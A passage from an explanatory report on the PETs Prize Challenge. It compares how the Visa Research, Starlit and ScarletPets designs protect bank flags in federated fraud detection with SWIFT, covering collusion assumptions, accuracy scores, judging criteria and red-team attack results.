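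The aggregator adds 79 and 47 modulo 100 to get 26, adds noise of, say, +1, and sends 27 to SWIFT. SWIFT adds back its two masks, 85 in total, and gets 12, which is the sum of the banks' updates, 9 and 2, plus the noise. SWIFT can't tell which updates the banks chose, and the aggregator learns nothing about them because it never sees the masks.

The system gives no formal differential-privacy guarantee. The team considered the accuracy loss too high, given that SWIFT could infer many flags anyway. Instead, it tested an attacker who already knew 20% of the flags and tried to guess the others. In this test, always guessing "normal" would be right 82% of the time:

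| Noise | Attacker is right | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.79 |
| Light | 86% | 0.70 |
| Moderate | 80% | 0.65 |
| Heavy | 57% | 0.13 |

In the paper's main result, a simple model on SWIFT's data scores 0.6, and sharing flags raises the score to 0.7. At the noise level used for this result, the attacker still does slightly better than it would by always guessing "normal". Adding enough noise to prevent this removes half of the improvement.

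The official result was worse. The challenge's platform limited running time to three hours, which was enough for only one pass over the data instead of 20. The federated model scored 0.49, lower than the simple model's score without any bank data.

Once the model is in use, SWIFT and the bank select the right prediction in a similar way, without the aggregator. If the two possible predictions differ, SWIFT can tell from the selected one whether the account has a flag. The team tried adding noise to the predictions, but SWIFT can query the model repeatedly and average the noise away.

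A malicious SWIFT could also fill a batch with payments to one account, so that the noisy total reveals that account's flag. A malicious bank could lie about its flags. Arora and colleagues suggested commitments and zero-knowledge proofs against both attacks but did not build them.

### Starlit: flags without names

Starlit, from the software company Privitar, University College London and Cardiff University, shared first prize in the UK with a team from the University of Cambridge. Abadi, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Starlit*, again assume that all parties are honest-but-curious. They add a party called the flag collector, which receives the flags without learning whose they are:

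1. SWIFT and each bank run a private set intersection, a protocol that here tells the bank which of its customers' details match SWIFT's records.
2. SWIFT gives each payment a random number and tells the banks involved which accounts it concerns.
3. For each number, the bank sends the collector the account's flag and whether the details matched. It sometimes reverses the flag at random.
4. SWIFT and the collector train decision trees together using SecureBoost, an existing method that relies on homomorphic encryption.

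Only two parties take part in the last step, however many banks there are. Each bank sends its data independently, so the others can continue if one drops out. The banks learn which of their customers appear in SWIFT's data, and the collector can count the payments between each pair of banks.

The random reversals add very little protection. Under *randomised response*, one of the methods the team tested, a bank reports the wrong flag with probability

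$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The Starlit team chose an epsilon of 10, which reverses about one flag in 22,000. DrivenData described an epsilon of about 5 as weak privacy in its rules for the UK challenge. Starlit's protection therefore depends almost entirely on the collector and SWIFT not pooling their data. SWIFT knows which account belongs to each random number, so together they could read nearly every flag correctly. The security proof does not cover this case because it allows for only one curious party at a time.

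Starlit's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.65, depending on the training settings. It is hard to judge how far these fall below a centralised model's score, because the paper shows that score only as a line in a graph. The "baseline" of 0.47 that Starlit surpasses is SecureBoost with shallower trees, not a centralised model. Abadi and colleagues argue that encryption itself does not reduce accuracy, because SecureBoost performs the same calculation as its unencrypted counterpart. They leave protection against malicious parties to future work.

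### Why the designs differed

The three teams read the same profile but made different assumptions about collusion:

| Who pools their data | ScarletPets | Visa Research | Starlit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT and one bank | SWIFT gets the key and can test any account it can guess | Other banks' flags stay hidden during training | Other banks' flags still go only to the collector, but the proof does not cover this case |
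| SWIFT and the helper | There is no helper | They can work out every flag used in training | They can link almost every true flag to an account |

Visa Research's design suits a federation that fears a disloyal or hacked bank, provided an independent organisation can run the aggregator. ScarletPets' design makes more sense if no such organisation exists and the banks trust one another with the key. None of the three designs protects against an intruder who takes over a bank and falsifies its data, although the organisers specifically mentioned compromised banks.

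The teams' choice of tools depended on the organisers' rules as well as the threat profile. The organisers excluded special hardware, including TEEs, because they wanted to run every entry on identical machines and could not provide such hardware. The lack of TEEs in the entries is therefore not evidence that they suit this problem badly. A TEE might have replaced Visa Research's aggregator or Starlit's collector, though this would have required trusting a chip maker.

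The scoring mattered too. Judges awarded points out of 100 as follows:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 35 |
| Accuracy | 20 |
| Efficiency and scalability | 20 |
| Usability and explainability | 10 |
| Innovation | 10 |
| Adaptability to other uses | 5 |

An entry had to reach a minimum level of both privacy and accuracy to score on the other criteria. The privacy score depended on how much information leaked at a fixed level of accuracy, and on how clearly the team could demonstrate its guarantees to a regulator or data owner. None of the criteria covered poisoning. Protection against malicious parties usually takes extra computation, so a team that added it risked losing efficiency points.

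Asif and colleagues list the scores of four US entries on the challenge's platform. The federated scores are for three ways of dividing the banks' data:

| Entry | US award | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScarletPets | First | 0.97 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.89 |
| PPMLHuskies | Second | 0.98 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.95 |
| ILLIDAN Lab | Third | 0.45 | 0.68, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Visa Research | Special recognition | 0.79 | 0.52, 0.51, 0.46 |

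ScarletPets' figures differ from those on the public leaderboard. The team says its final run failed on the third division because of a platform fault.

The table also shows why a private model's loss against a centralised one can be a misleading measure. ILLIDAN Lab's federated model far outperformed its centralised model, which suggests that the centralised model was poor, not that privacy improved accuracy. The choice of model and features could also matter more than the flags. In its own tests, ScarletPets scored 0.91 without any bank data, while Visa Research's centralised model scored only 0.79 with it.

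### What the attackers found

In the US, seven teams submitted complete entries to the financial track and four reached the attack phase, according to Qi, in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*. The attackers first studied the teams' concept papers, then had two and a half weeks with the full source code. UK attackers had about two months for the papers and three weeks for the attacks, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

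Judges gave each attack up to 40 points for how completely it broke a system's privacy claims, 30 for how realistic it was, 20 for whether it worked against other systems, and 10 for novelty.

The winning US attackers, ETH SRI from ETH Zurich, focused on finding out whether an account had a flag. They reported attacks with "near-perfect accuracy" that worked against different kinds of system. The runner-up, Anthony Cardillo, a doctor who competed alone as Entmoot, traced through the source code to find places where teams had implemented sound cryptography incorrectly.

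The organisers did not publish details of ETH SRI's attacks, so it is unclear which entries it broke. The attacks may have exploited programming errors, or the leakage that both Asif and colleagues and Arora and colleagues considered unavoidable. A team can fix an error, but unavoidable leakage would require SWIFT and the banks to agree that SWIFT may learn some flags. ScarletPets kept its first place after the attacks, but that is weak evidence of how well its system withstood them.

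### Testing custom designs, and later use

In RTAU's 2024 interview with winners of the challenge, Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics said that designing a new federated system was easier than testing it by attacking it. Each system was custom-made and had many parts, and every part needed testing again for each new design. Weldon expected common protocols to emerge within a few years, as they had for online commerce.

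Michael Fenton of Trūata, the winning attack team in the UK, said that small but critical flaws in the overall design could cause privacy breaches in most of the systems Trūata had seen. Fenton blamed the habit of adding privacy tools to existing systems to save time and money, when the best solution might be to start again.

The three designs support Weldon's point. Each combines at least two privacy tools in its own way, so we would learn nothing about Starlit's collector by testing ScarletPets' filters. A shared design that many people have attacked would be safer, even if it fit SWIFT's data slightly less well.

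The challenge's terms allowed SWIFT to discuss adopting a winning system but did not commit either side to anything. None of the three papers reports that its system was tested on real payments or used by SWIFT or a bank. Asif and colleagues call their design "eminently deployable" because it requires few changes to existing systems, but they write that real-world use would first require a way to handle banks that drop out.
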